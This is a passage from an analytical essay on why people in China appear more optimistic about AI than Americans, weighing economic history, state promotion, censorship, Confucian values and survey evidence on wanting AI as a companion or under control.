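In the Asterisk magazine essay *Boarding China's Last Bus* (2026), Zilan Qian argues that much of the apparent enthusiasm for AI in China may be fear of falling behind. She traces this fear to the reform of state industry. In 1997 the government decided to consolidate its strategic enterprises and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million people had lost their jobs in the state sector. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the northeastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost theirs. State jobs had also provided housing, medical care, childcare and a pension. The government offered allowances, retraining and tax breaks, but the money was often too little or never arrived.

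Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta, near Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Qian thinks this contrast shaped how people understood the layoffs. Some people were getting rich just as others lost everything, so many concluded that those who failed had been lazy or unskilled. Official language about self-improvement encouraged the same conclusion.

The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude the "last bus" mentality: people see each new opportunity as the final one and expect to be shut out for good if they miss it. According to Qian, people saw learning English this way around 2000, learning to program in the late 2010s, and AI in 2023, when more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses. In 2026 thousands of people queued outside technology companies so that engineers could install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, although the state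 had repeatedly warned about its security risks. This is evidence against the view that the Chinese public simply follows the government on AI.

If Qian is right, the surveys are ambiguous. A person who agrees that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks may like the products, or may think it too risky to go without them. Qian cites figures of 95% for willingness to accept AI and 49% for the belief that it will replace jobs. Ipsos's yearly AI Monitor (2026) also found doubts, with 79% of people in China not always trusting AI tools but using them anyway, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific markets it compared. In S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026), about half of internet users in both China and the United States agreed that AI might replace their jobs. So feeling safer in their jobs doesn't seem to be why people in China are more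 optimistic.

Qian's evidence linking the layoffs to views on AI is historical and anecdotal. She offers no data showing that people whose families went through the layoffs think about AI differently from people whose families did not. Eastern Europe also lost a great many state jobs in the 1990s, which is a problem for a simple version of the argument. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, only 42% of people in Poland, 41% in Romania and 37% in Hungary think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. If Qian replied that these countries had no boom on China's scale at the same time, and that their voters could remove a government they blamed, then the boom and the political system would explain at least as much as the layoffs.

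The argument is also about jobs and daily use, so it would need an extra step to explain views on catastrophe. People who regard technological change as unstoppable might decide that worrying about extinction is pointless. But people who are resigned in this way can think a catastrophe quite likely and still install the latest AI agent. The harmony explanation predicts instead that people have little fear of catastrophe.

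### Technology that improved life, and national pride

Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, especially among people who prospered in the 1990s. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 km of it in 2025. Many people went from cash to paying by phone without ever having a bank card. People who have lived through changes like these have good reason to expect benefits from the next invention.

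The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey offers broader support for an economic explanation. In emerging economies, 90% of people expect benefits from AI, compared with 79% in advanced economies, and 82% have experienced or observed benefits, compared with 65%. The researchers suggest that AI may be more useful where it fills gaps, such as a shortage of doctors. Concern about specific harms is nearly the same, at 78% in emerging economies and 79% in advanced ones.

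The gap between Chinese and American views is also wider on AI's benefits than on its risks, so the economic explanation fits better than the harmony explanation.

Survey results differ on how much worry about AI depends on a country's income. The Pew Research Center's 37-country survey found that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). The University of Melbourne researchers used a ready-made list of harms, and such a list may make people worry in any country.

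Growth alone doesn't make people feel secure. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, points to different economic outlooks and job prospects for young people in the two countries. Yet Qian puts youth unemployment in China at close to 17%, and PBS News' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) reports that workers there fear for their jobs too. China is one of five countries in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey where job loss is the top concern about AI or tied for it. If Wei is right, young Chinese must be judging their prospects by more than the current job market, such as how much better off they are than their parents.

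Past improvements could affect fear of catastrophe only if people generalize loosely from them. Someone who has seen several technologies cause disruption but leave most people richer may expect the same of a superintelligent machine. This is understandable, but railways and phones are poor evidence about a machine that could escape human control. None of these surveys asked whether people reason this way.

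National pride would explain opposition to a pause in AI development better than it explains a lack of fear. Every Chinese pupil learns that the Qing dynasty missed the industrial revolution, and that European and Japanese armies then defeated and humiliated China. The slogan "those who fall behind get beaten," which Mao adapted from Stalin, sums up the lesson. Someone who takes it to heart sees slowing down as a danger to the nation, and might oppose a pause even while thinking that AI could destroy humanity. Qian cites the curriculum and official language as evidence, but these show what people hear rather than how proud they feel.

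### State promotion, competing firms and deleted posts

In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Yaqiu Wang, 2026) describes how subsidies, procurement, state-backed finance and research funding have since pushed companies and local governments towards this goal. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts this national mission with Western policy documents that present AI as a source of risk. The article relies on those documents and on conversations with 25 professionals in Australia, China and the United States. These sources are reasonable evidence about why institutions adopt AI quickly or slowly, but not about what the public fears.

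State media also promote AI directly. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) describes upbeat articles in the People's Daily, the party newspaper, about new work in data labelling, AI video generation and training industrial robots. But this promotion doesn't always persuade people. In January 2026 state media remade "New Boy", a much-loved 1999 song about Windows 98 and a bright future, as "New Bot". Qian reports that the remake was not a hit, and that people went back to the original and left comments mourning the lost optimism of that time.

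Beijing's emphasis on practical uses of AI might make people less afraid of catastrophe by keeping it out of the conversation. *The New York Times* interviewed Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in May 2026. According to an AI-written summary of the interview in the blog post *America and China have different attitudes about and approaches to AI* (2026), Chan says that Beijing wants AI in food delivery, health care and factories and is not especially focused on human-level AI. He adds that a shrinking workforce makes automation easier to accept. If the AI that people hear about delivers food and reads X-rays, they may not think about whether AI might take over the world. Their calm would then come from what they picture when they hear "AI" rather than from any view about harmony.

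Competition among internet firms probably adds to this by making AI cheap and hard to avoid, but the evidence is thin. It is mostly scenes like the OpenClaw queues, where companies' own engineers did the installing, and Wang's remark that Chinese users readily adopt useful, affordable tools. The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey found that people who expect or have experienced benefits from AI trust it more, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.57. Firms that get people to use AI may therefore raise trust in it, although people who already trust AI are also more likely to try it. Either way, the evidence concerns products people already have.

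Censorship is the most obvious reason to doubt that the polls show what people would think in freer conditions. Wang reports that censors removed articles in which writers urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticized facial recognition in the Beijing subway and later a national system of online identification. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

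None of these examples concerns extinction or loss of control. They criticise the government's conduct and strategy, which a warning about superintelligence need not do. Wang also notes that people can discuss job losses and scams, especially if they present the problem as one of responsible governance. *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the official trade union newspaper warned that 70 million jobs face displacement. On 23 October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be prudent about the pace of AI deployment in labour-intensive industries.

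Censorship fits the job figures rather well. People in China may discuss jobs fairly openly, and they are about as worried about them as Americans are. If censorship explains the differences between the two countries, the big ones should appear on subjects that are harder to discuss. But even on jobs, people may be unaware of some of the losses. According to Reuters' *China Inc Deploys 'Quiet' Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026), Chinese firms are cutting jobs quietly and avoiding mass layoffs to maintain stability.

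The lack of independent organizations may have a more important effect on fear of catastrophe. Wang writes that the government has dismantled the groups that could turn private concern into public pressure. In the United States, campaigners, open letters and lawsuits keep AI risks in the news. In China, a worried scientist can speak, but no independent movement exists to repeat the warning for years until it reaches the general public. This seems plausible to me as a partial cause, but Wang's evidence about the organizations doesn't show what the public would believe if they existed.

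### What a comparison of countries can tell

The harmony explanation and these alternatives imply different patterns across countries. If Confucian ideas matter most, countries that share them should resemble China even when they are rich or have a free press. If growth matters most, people in fast-growing countries without a Confucian tradition should be optimistic too. If censorship and state promotion matter most, China should differ from its democratic neighbours.

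In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, the share of people who think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks is 34 points higher in China than in the United States. The share averages 38% in advanced economies and about 50% in emerging ones. In South Korea, Singapore and Japan, which are advanced economies with a Confucian heritage, it averages just under 46%, about 8 points above the average for all advanced economies, including these three. If we treat those 8 points as the effect of Confucian heritage, and assume that this effect and any others simply add up, the gap between China and the United States divides roughly as follows.

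| Part of the gap between the United States and China | Points |
|---|---|
| The United States is below the average advanced economy | 3 |
| Emerging economies are above advanced ones | 12 |
| Confucian heritage, estimated from South Korea, Singapore and Japan | 8 |
| Remainder particular to China | 11 |
| Total | 34 |

On this estimate, a Confucian heritage accounts for about a quarter of the gap. South Korea and Singapore are the two most optimistic advanced economies in the survey. But the estimate is very rough, since using Japan alone gives an effect of 3 points and using South Korea alone gives 11. The three countries also share other things, such as large electronics industries, so 8 points is better read as the effect of everything they have in common than as the effect of harmony ethics. The remaining 11 points could come from state promotion, censorship, the experience of the 1990s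 or something else.

Optimism is also common in countries without a Confucian tradition, at 55% in India and Saudi Arabia, 53% in the United Arab Emirates, and 51% in South Africa and Türkiye. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China are excited about AI, compared with 79% in India, 77% in Thailand and 76% in Indonesia. But 63% of people in India and 61% in Thailand are also nervous about it, while Ipsos singles out China, Indonesia and South Korea as highly enthusiastic without the same unease. This calm enthusiasm is closer to what the harmony explanation predicts, but it is also found in Indonesia, which is mostly Muslim.

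South Korea is the strongest evidence for the harmony explanation and the hardest case to explain by censorship. It is a democracy with a free press, yet the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that only 16% of its people were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about half of Americans. Confidence about jobs explains little of this calm. Two-thirds of South Korean internet users in the S&P Global survey think AI might replace their jobs, and in the Ipsos survey 55% of South Koreans expect it to make the job market worse, while only 14% expect an improvement. Seeing AI as a partner probably explains little of it either, since Gal placed South Korea nearest the tool end of her spectrum.

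By contrast, Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes little confidence among Japanese people that AI will improve people's lives. But this may be changing. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that ChatGPT and Gemini each increased their share of Japanese users by 15.5 points within a year, and that trust rose along with use. If a year of using chatbots can noticeably change Japanese attitudes, the earlier pessimism was probably not deeply rooted in Japanese culture, and Chinese optimism may not be deeply rooted in Chinese culture either.

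China also looks less unusual when surveys from different years are compared. In 2022, average scores for whether benefits outweigh risks were fairly similar in Brazil (5.0), India (5.2) and China (5.4). By 2024 Brazil had fallen to 4.5 and India to 4.6, while China had slipped only to 5.2. So China stands out from these two countries largely because their optimism fell further. Economic growth can't easily explain this, since India's economy was growing fast throughout. Censorship could explain it if alarming stories about AI reached Brazilians and Indians but not the Chinese. A defender of the harmony explanation could reply that the Chinese heard the same stories and took them more calmly.

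Confidence in the authorities is another possible explanation. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, a clear majority considers existing AI safeguards sufficient in only six countries: India, Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. The same six countries are the most optimistic about AI's benefits and risks. Across individuals, the belief that regulation is adequate correlates with trust in AI at 0.67, but it is unclear which causes the other. People may also be expressing general confidence rather than judging the rules, since Nigeria doesn't have stricter AI laws than the European Union. Still, this confidence could plausibly affect views on catastrophe, because someone who thinks the authorities have AI under control has less reason to fear losing control of it.

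Taiwan would be the most useful comparison, but the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey left it out. It shares China's main language and much of its Confucian tradition, but it is a rich democracy with a free press. If people in Taiwan were nearly as relaxed about AI as people on the mainland, growth and censorship would both look weaker as explanations. If they resembled Norwegians or Spaniards instead, the harmony explanation would look doubtful. The survey would also have to ask about extinction and loss of control.

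Researchers could also separate the causes within China. If Qian is right, people from families hit by the layoffs should be both keener to adopt AI and more anxious about it than other people. Asking people whether AI is useful and whether they could get by without it would help distinguish those who adopt it because they like it from those who adopt it out of fear. To study the effect of censorship, researchers could compare people who read foreign news with similar people who do not, although those who seek out foreign news may differ in other ways.

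### Culture and economic experience together

The harmony explanation is compatible with these others, because culture and economic experience can act together. Valuing harmony might make people less afraid of AI only if technology has recently improved their lives. This would roughly fit the surveys, since the effect would be large in China and small in Japan, where growth has been slow for three decades, while Nigerians could be optimistic for other reasons.

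If Confucian harmony ethics reduces fear of AI only under the right economic conditions, the comparison with Japan does not rule it out as an explanation. But differences between countries then become weak evidence for or against it. It has to be tested on individuals in China, where it predicts that valuing harmony reduces fear most among people who prospered over the past thirty years.

Culture might also influence how people respond to a threat. The Chinese workers Qian describes respond to disruption by improving themselves, and self-cultivation is one of the Confucian themes that Song uses to explain calm about AI. Qian traces this response to a more recent source, the Social Darwinist belief that laid-off workers deserved their fate. Her account seems better for the northeast, where laid-off workers in the city of Liaoyang protested in 2002 and the authorities jailed their leaders.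 People may have turned to self-improvement because protest had failed, and found traditional reasons for it afterwards.

Finally, Confucianism could have contributed to the growth itself. Some scholars credit East Asia's rapid development partly to a Confucian respect for education and thrift. If they are right, Confucianism contributed to Chinese optimism about AI by encouraging the schooling and saving that helped produce advances such as high-speed trains. A Chinese person could then be optimistic because of Confucian tradition and still see AI as only a tool.

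## Whether Chinese respondents want AI as a companion

Confucian ideas about harmony can make AI look like a partner only if people apply those ideas to AI. Psychologists have come fairly close to testing whether people do by asking respondents in China and elsewhere what kind of relationship they want with AI. Chinese respondents generally want a closer relationship than Americans do, but it is much less clear that a relational outlook is the reason.

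### Independent and interdependent selves

Cultural psychologists distinguish two models of the self, or sets of ideas about what a person is and how people relate to their surroundings. In the independent model, people see themselves as unique and separate from others, act on their own goals and feelings, and try to change their surroundings to suit those goals and feelings. In the interdependent model, people see themselves as connected to others and to their surroundings, so they pay close attention to what others think and adjust to what the situation requires. A new employee with an independent outlook might ask to move a weekly meeting that clashes with the gym, while one with an interdependent outlook would be more likely to exercise at another time.

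The interdependent model overlaps with the Confucian idea of the relational person, but the Confucian idea is a philosophical view of what makes someone a person, and it brings duties with it, especially to parents. The interdependent model only describes how people see themselves, and it fits many people who have no Confucian heritage. Someone can also adjust readily to others without practising harmony in Yan Ying's sense, which requires a minister to tell the duke when his plan has a flaw. A very interdependent minister might instead agree with everything, as Liangqiu Ju did.

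Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, extend the two models to AI by counting it as part of a person's environment. They reason that people who want to shape their environment will want to control AI, while people who are happy for their environment to shape them will want to connect with AI and be more willing to let it act on its own. They expected European Americans to lean towards control, Chinese respondents to lean towards connection, and African Americans to fall in between, because earlier research had found both models among African Americans.

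### The Stanford surveys

Ge and colleagues tested the assumption about environments in a pilot survey of 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people. Participants saw seven pictures, each with two arrows of varying sizes between a person and the environment. They chose the one closest to their ideal, from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). The averages were 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese participants. The Chinese average differs reliably from the other two, but all three are within half a point of the middle of the scale, so no group's ideal, on average, was to dominate the environment or submit to it.

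The main study surveyed a different group of 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese respondents. Each read about one imaginary future AI, which might run a home, look after people's well-being, help a team work together, teach, monitor endangered species or find errors on an assembly line. They then rated, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), how important it is for people to control what the AI does and how important it is to feel connected to it.

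| Average importance, from 1 to 5 | European American | African American | Chinese | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the AI | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 0.05 |
| Connection with the AI | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 0.17 |

The effect size, eta squared, is the share of variation in the answers that is associated with a person's group. An effect of 0.05 means that 5% of the variation in how much people value control is between groups and 95% is among people in the same group. By the usual rules of thumb, 0.05 is a small to medium effect and 0.17 is a large one.

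If we picked one European American and one Chinese respondent at random, and answers followed a bell curve, the European American would value control more about 65% of the time. The Chinese respondent would value connection more about 79% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if the groups did not differ. The difference over connection is therefore substantial, while someone who knew a few people from each group could easily miss the difference over control.

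Respondents also made nine choices between a more passive and a more active version of their ideal AI. The groups differed most on these choices, with an effect size of 0.33. The shares below are calculated from the averages Ge and colleagues report for each choice.

| Share who preferred an AI that... | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
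| has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| needs care from people as well as giving it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| interacts with people on terms made by AI | 20% | 20% | 52% |

If most Chinese respondents really want machines that have feelings and need looking after, the idea of AI as a partner has some appeal beyond philosophers and computer scientists such as Yi Zeng. The answers about whose terms apply are more surprising, since living on an AI's terms means giving up a good deal of control, but respondents may have had something less drastic in mind. For example, someone who had just read about an AI teacher could reasonably want the teacher to set the lesson.

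### Wanting connection and keeping control

Chinese respondents still wanted control over AI. Their average for control, 3.72, was well above the middle of the scale and almost the same as their average for connection. *How Culture Shapes What People Want from AI* (2024), Stanford HAI's article about the research, makes the same point. European Americans wanted a lot of control and not much connection, while Chinese respondents wanted a fair amount of both, so the two groups disagree mainly about whether people should also feel connected to AI.

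The wishes for control and connection hardly compete within individuals either. Across the whole sample, the correlation between valuing control and valuing connection was −0.24, so how much someone wants one only weakly predicts how much they want the other. This is a difficulty for the harmony explanation, because people who want to connect with AI but also control it presumably think something could go wrong if they didn't control it.

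The questions were also about an ideal AI, which people may not expect to get. A respondent in Beijing might want a warm, spontaneous home assistant but expect companies to build a manipulative one. People may also see less need to control an AI that they imagine at its best.

### Other explanations of the gap

The three samples differed in age, gender and income. The Chinese respondents were 32 on average, compared with 40 for the European Americans and 37 for the African Americans. About 70% of them were men, compared with 46% and 52%, and they placed higher on their own country's income scale. When Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, the gap between European American and Chinese respondents went from 0.49 to 0.44 points for control and from 1.20 to 1.25 for connection. These differences therefore don't explain the result, but others might, such as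 education or how useful respondents expected AI to be.

About a third of the Chinese recruits failed the attention checks, against roughly one in ten European Americans. Ge and colleagues excluded those who failed, and found the same results with them included. Some research has also found that East Asians are more likely than Americans to choose the middle of a rating scale. This could explain part of the small difference over control, since it would pull a high rating down towards 3. But it cannot explain the difference over connection, where the Chinese average is above the middle and the European American average is below it. Translation could affect both results, because the Chinese respondents answered in Chinese, and words for "control" and "connection" may sound warmer or colder in one language than in the other.

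The biggest gap in the argument is that Ge and colleagues measured the model of the self in the pilot and the wish for connection in the main study, with different people. The Chinese group scored higher on both, but this cannot show whether the individuals in China with the most interdependent ideals are the ones who want to feel connected to AI. Other differences between China and the United States, such as chatbots designed as friends or films with kinder robots, could have produced the same averages.

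The researchers also analyzed why Chinese respondents preferred more active AI. The importance respondents placed on connection with AI statistically accounted for about 31% of the difference between Chinese and European American respondents, and the importance of control over it for about 13%, which leaves more than half unexplained. Both are attitudes to AI, so the analysis doesn't test whether views of the self explain the difference. Respondents also answered everything in one sitting, so the causation could be reversed. People may want a connection with AI because they like the idea of it having feelings.

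African American respondents wanted more connection with AI than European Americans did, as Ge and colleagues had predicted. Because the two groups live in the same country and use much the same products, this makes it less likely that Chinese apps or Chinese state media fully explain the Chinese responses. But it also shows that people can want more connection with AI without any Confucian background. The African American results don't fully fit the theory either, since in the pilot this group did not differ reliably from European Americans in how they saw the person and the environment.

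Neither survey included questions about Confucian values, harmony or catastrophe. The surveys support the claim that Chinese people are more open to a relationship with AI, but not the claim that Confucianism explains this openness. Ge and colleagues say only that interdependence has roots in philosophical traditions that see people as closely connected to one another and as part of nature, without singling out Confucianism.

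### Chatbots and robots as company

*East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) describes two studies in which Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine compared attitudes to chatbots as companions. The first involved 675 university students in Canada, of East Asian or European descent, and the second involved 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Participants said how much they would expect to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot, and how they would feel if somebody else formed a social bond with one.

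In Canada, students of East Asian descent were less uncomfortable than students of European descent about other people bonding with chatbots. Among the students of East Asian descent, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than those born in Canada. In a second study, Chinese and Japanese adults were more positive about talking to chatbots than Americans were.

The most informative comparison is between East Asian students born in Canada and those born abroad. They have similar ancestry, so the difference probably comes from where they grew up. That fits a cultural explanation, but it also fits others, because a student who grew up in Shanghai or Seoul has had different schools, apps and news as well as different traditions. Students who have recently moved abroad may also be lonelier than those with family nearby, which would give them more reason to look forward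 to talking to a chatbot. Following the same students for several years after they arrive would help separate these causes. If loneliness is responsible, their interest should fall as they make friends, even if their values stay the same.

Folk and his colleagues attribute the difference mainly to anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things. Chinese participants anthropomorphized technology most, followed by Japanese and then American participants. The researchers connect this to the history of animistic religions in East Asia, which hold that objects and natural features can have spirits. They also considered whether the difference arises because people in East Asia are more used to social chatbots, and Setionago reports that exposure to technology accounted for only part of it.

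Animism is a separate tradition from Confucian harmony. It is closer to the Shinto and Buddhist beliefs that Gal used to explain why Japan is near the partner end of her spectrum. Mencius put things in the outermost grade of concern and did not suggest that they have feelings. If Chinese people enjoy chatbots because they anthropomorphize them, we can explain that enjoyment without a theory about relations between persons, let alone the Confucian idea of harmony.

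Anthropomorphism can also either raise or lower fear, because a person who attributes a mind to a machine can imagine that mind as kind, resentful or ambitious. In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, Chinese participants saw a service robot as more humanlike and warmer than American participants did, but no more competent. If Chinese people tend to imagine machines as having warm minds, they might fear them less. But perceived warmth would be a rather poor guide to advanced AI, because designers can make almost anything seem friendly.

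Earlier findings are mixed. Setionago notes that some earlier studies found Westerners more willing than East Asians to embrace robots. *Robots are friends as well as foes* (2021), which compares the United States and China, also describes previous results as contradictory and argues that people have positive and negative feelings about robots at once. This could explain some of the contradiction, since researchers who ask only about enjoyment, or only about threats, will record only one kind of feeling. A single scale running from partner to rival would not identify people who see AI as both.

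*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* suggests that socially anxious students may fear judgment more in a culture that values interpersonal harmony and "face" (*mianzi*, a person's standing in the eyes of others). They may then trust chatbots because chatbots do not judge them. The paper calls this speculation, since the study didn't measure the cultural factors. If this is right, students would turn to AI for relief from the demands of harmony, which is almost the opposite of the psychology that the harmony explanation assumes.

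### Relational and Confucian values measured in the same people

Comparisons between countries can't show that relational values are responsible, so the most useful studies measure both values and attitudes in the same people. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, surveyed 843 people in China aged 18 to 29 who had used a companion chatbot within the previous three months. They filled in a standard nine-item scale that measures how far people define themselves through their close relationships. The scale comes much closer to measuring the idea of the relational person than a picture of two arrows does.

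Young Chinese users who defined themselves more through others used chatbots for company slightly more, but the correlation was only 0.13, so differences in relational outlook account for under 2% of the differences in use. Loneliness predicted use better, with a correlation of 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the differences. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, or heavy use may make people lonelier, and a survey taken at one time can't show which.

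Xiao's sample contained only users, which could hide a stronger connection. The survey would not show whether relational people are far more likely to try a companion chatbot, or whether some refuse to because they consider it a poor substitute for their friends. Use is also only a rough sign of how people see AI, since a person may chat with an app every evening and think of it as a game.

Relational users also seem to lose more when AI replaces time with people. Xiao asked whether chatting with AI had taken time from meeting friends and family in person. Heavier users more often said it had, and those who said so tended to be lonelier. This link between heavier use, lost time with people and loneliness was clear only among users with a moderately or highly relational outlook. It fits the view of the Confucian scholars who object to care robots and companion robots because they worry that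 AI can damage the relationships that make people who they are. However, the users were judging their own behaviour, and lonely people may be quicker to blame the app.

Li, Huang and Furuoka (2026), in *AI overuse in education extending the technology acceptance model*, measured Confucian values directly among educators at six universities in the Chinese city of Chongqing. Educators who found AI writing tools useful were more satisfied with them, and the connection was stronger among those who held Confucian values more strongly. Li and colleagues attribute this to the Confucian concern for collective welfare, which leads educators to value a tool that helps them do their duty to students and colleagues. This is evidence that Confucian values can affect how people in China respond to AI. But the effect concerns satisfaction with AI as a useful tool, which doesn't show that the educators want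 it as a companion.

In *AI Perceptions Across Cultures*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) suggest that China's emphasis on community and "societal harmony" may make people there more favourable to AI. They asked 52 people in Germany and 60 in China to judge short statements about what AI might do within ten years, including that it might come to see humans as a threat. Their questionnaire also covered trust in others, readiness to use technology and willingness to take risks, but not harmony. They recruited through friends and acquaintances, so their results are weak evidence about either country as a whole.

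Brauner and colleagues' Chinese participants were more optimistic than the Germans about what AI would do for society, but they gave risk and benefit nearly equal weight (0.46 and 0.48) when judging whether a development would be good or bad. The Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk (0.72 and 0.34). Brauner and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Sindermann and others, which found that AI was more acceptable to Chinese than to German participants but could not confirm any difference in how much the two groups feared it. Liking AI more apparently doesn't mean fearing it less, and a questionnaire about companionship mostly measures liking.

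*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), the largest recent study of values and AI, suggests looking for an explanation outside relational values. It analysed answers to the World Values Survey from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories. The best predictor of whether someone considered AI good for humanity was whether they thought science and technology make the world better. This belief was among the leading predictors in all 24 samples, which included Japan, Singapore and Taiwan but not mainland China.

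Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. The share who considered AI good for humanity ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups, so most of the disagreement was among people with broadly similar values. Secular thinking was associated with a better view of AI in one group and, less certainly, with a worse view in another. Relational values might likewise make a person in Chengdu warmer towards AI and a person in Chicago more protective of human company. If so, a researcher who assumed that relational values have the same effect everywhere could find no effect and wrongly conclude that they don't matter.

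### A study that would settle the point

Researchers would need to measure relational outlook, Confucian values and attitudes to AI in the same people, in at least China and the United States, and preferably Taiwan. The samples should represent each population, including older and rural people, whom online surveys in China tend to miss. Respondents should answer the questions about values a week or two before any question about AI, so that a wish to seem consistent doesn't create a link between their answers.

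Researchers should measure whether people define themselves through close relationships separately from whether they feel a duty to their parents. They should also distinguish valuing harmony from merely avoiding arguments, or they will mistake Liangqiu Ju's sameness for harmony. On AI, they should ask separately whether people *want* it as a companion, whether they already see it as one, and whether they expect advanced AI to behave like one. Respondents should rate AI as a partner and as a threat on separate scales, since they may see it as both.

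A study would need a large sample because the effect is probably small. With 116 Chinese respondents, as in the Stanford study, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.26, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13, like Xiao's, they would need about 460 people. They would need more to control for loneliness, anthropomorphism, AI use, trust in government and belief in scientific progress, so a sensible study would include perhaps 2,000 people in each country.

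If the relational explanation is right, people in China with a more relational outlook should be keener to have AI as a companion than others there who are equally lonely and equally optimistic about science. The gap between China and the United States should also shrink considerably once researchers account for relational outlook. If only the first prediction holds, relational values affect individuals but do little to explain why the countries differ. If the gap shrinks instead when researchers account for anthropomorphism or belief in scientific progress, those are better explanations. To credit Confucianism in particular, researchers would also have to find that valuing harmony or duty to parents predicts wanting an AI companion better than a general sense of connection to others does.

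An experiment could then test cause and effect. Psychologists have long used short tasks to bring one model of the self to mind, such as circling every "we" or every "I" in a story. Researchers could randomly assign half of each sample to each version, then ask everyone what they want from AI. Such tasks have weak and short-lived effects, so a null result would prove little, but a clear difference between the two groups would be hard to explain by apps, income or censorship.

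The same study should make people choose between connection and control, because on a rating scale they can rate both highly. Respondents could compare a warm, attentive AI that nobody can switch off with a colder one that people can stop at any time. The Stanford ratings cannot distinguish people who want a companion only if they can switch it off from people who would give up the off switch to have one.

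## Whether hope for harmony goes with less fear of catastrophe

If the harmony explanation is right, people in China who are hopeful about living with advanced AI should be less afraid that it will destroy humanity. Yi Zeng and Kang Sun asked people in China about both in 2021. Roughly two-thirds thought very advanced AI could live in harmony with humans, and roughly two-thirds thought it would put human existence at risk, so many must have believed both.

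### The overlap in the 2021 survey

Zeng and Sun collected 1,032 valid questionnaires between 18 May and 14 July 2021 for *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. They defined strong AI as AI that matches or surpasses humans in all aspects of intelligence.

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | about 69% |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI | about 69% |
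| Strong AI poses existential risks to humans | 68.41% |
| Strong AI should be developed | 77.13% |

(The two harmony figures are 68.51% and 68.99%. Zeng and Sun give them one way round in one passage and the other way round in another, which makes no practical difference.)

The shares of respondents who were hopeful and fearful add up to more than 100%, so some people must have been both. If everyone answered both questions, the overlap is at least 69 + 68 − 100, or about 37%. Respondents could skip questions, but the minimum still holds if people who did so were kept in the total. Zeng and Sun seem to have kept them, because all four percentages correspond to whole numbers of people out of 1,032. Using the lower harmony figure, 707 people were hopeful and 706 saw an existential risk, so at least 381 were both.

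Those 381 people are 54% of the hopeful respondents. So most people who thought harmony with strong AI was possible also thought that strong AI endangers human existence. Hope clearly didn't remove the fear, but it could still have reduced it. To find out, we would need a cross-tabulation, which would show how common fear was among the hopeful respondents and among everyone else. The published totals are consistent with very different answers:

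| Possible arrangement | Fearful among the 707 hopeful | Fearful among the other 325 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap | 54% | 100% |
| No connection between hope and fear | 68% | 68% |
| Largest possible overlap | almost 100% | 0% |

Hope goes with much less fear in the first case, as the harmony explanation predicts, and with much more in the last. Zeng and Sun break down their results by profession and academic honours but do not report a cross-tabulation of hope against fear.

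The available breakdowns are mixed. The survey included 63 people with honours from Chinese AI and computing organizations, who were more likely than respondents as a whole to say that humans are willing to live in harmony with strong AI (76%) and somewhat more likely to see an existential risk (72%). But people working in AI were more optimistic about strong AI than people in other fields and less likely to see an existential risk, which is closer to what the harmony explanation predicts. Both comparisons are weak evidence, because the group of 63 is small and people who build AI may be confident in it for reasons unrelated to harmony.

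Respondents could also easily express both beliefs, because the question was whether strong AI *can* coexist harmoniously with humans. Someone who thinks a good outcome is possible but unlikely should say yes. Some respondents added that harmony would depend mainly on humans. Zeng hopes for symbiosis and warns of extinction, so he would presumably have answered yes to both questions.

Fear did not make most people want to stop developing strong AI, either. By the same arithmetic, at least 470 respondents, or 46%, thought that it poses existential risks and that people should develop it anyway. Respondents most often named higher productivity as a benefit and AI that nobody could control as a risk. Some wrote of AI ruling, enslaving or destroying humanity.

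### Who answered, and when

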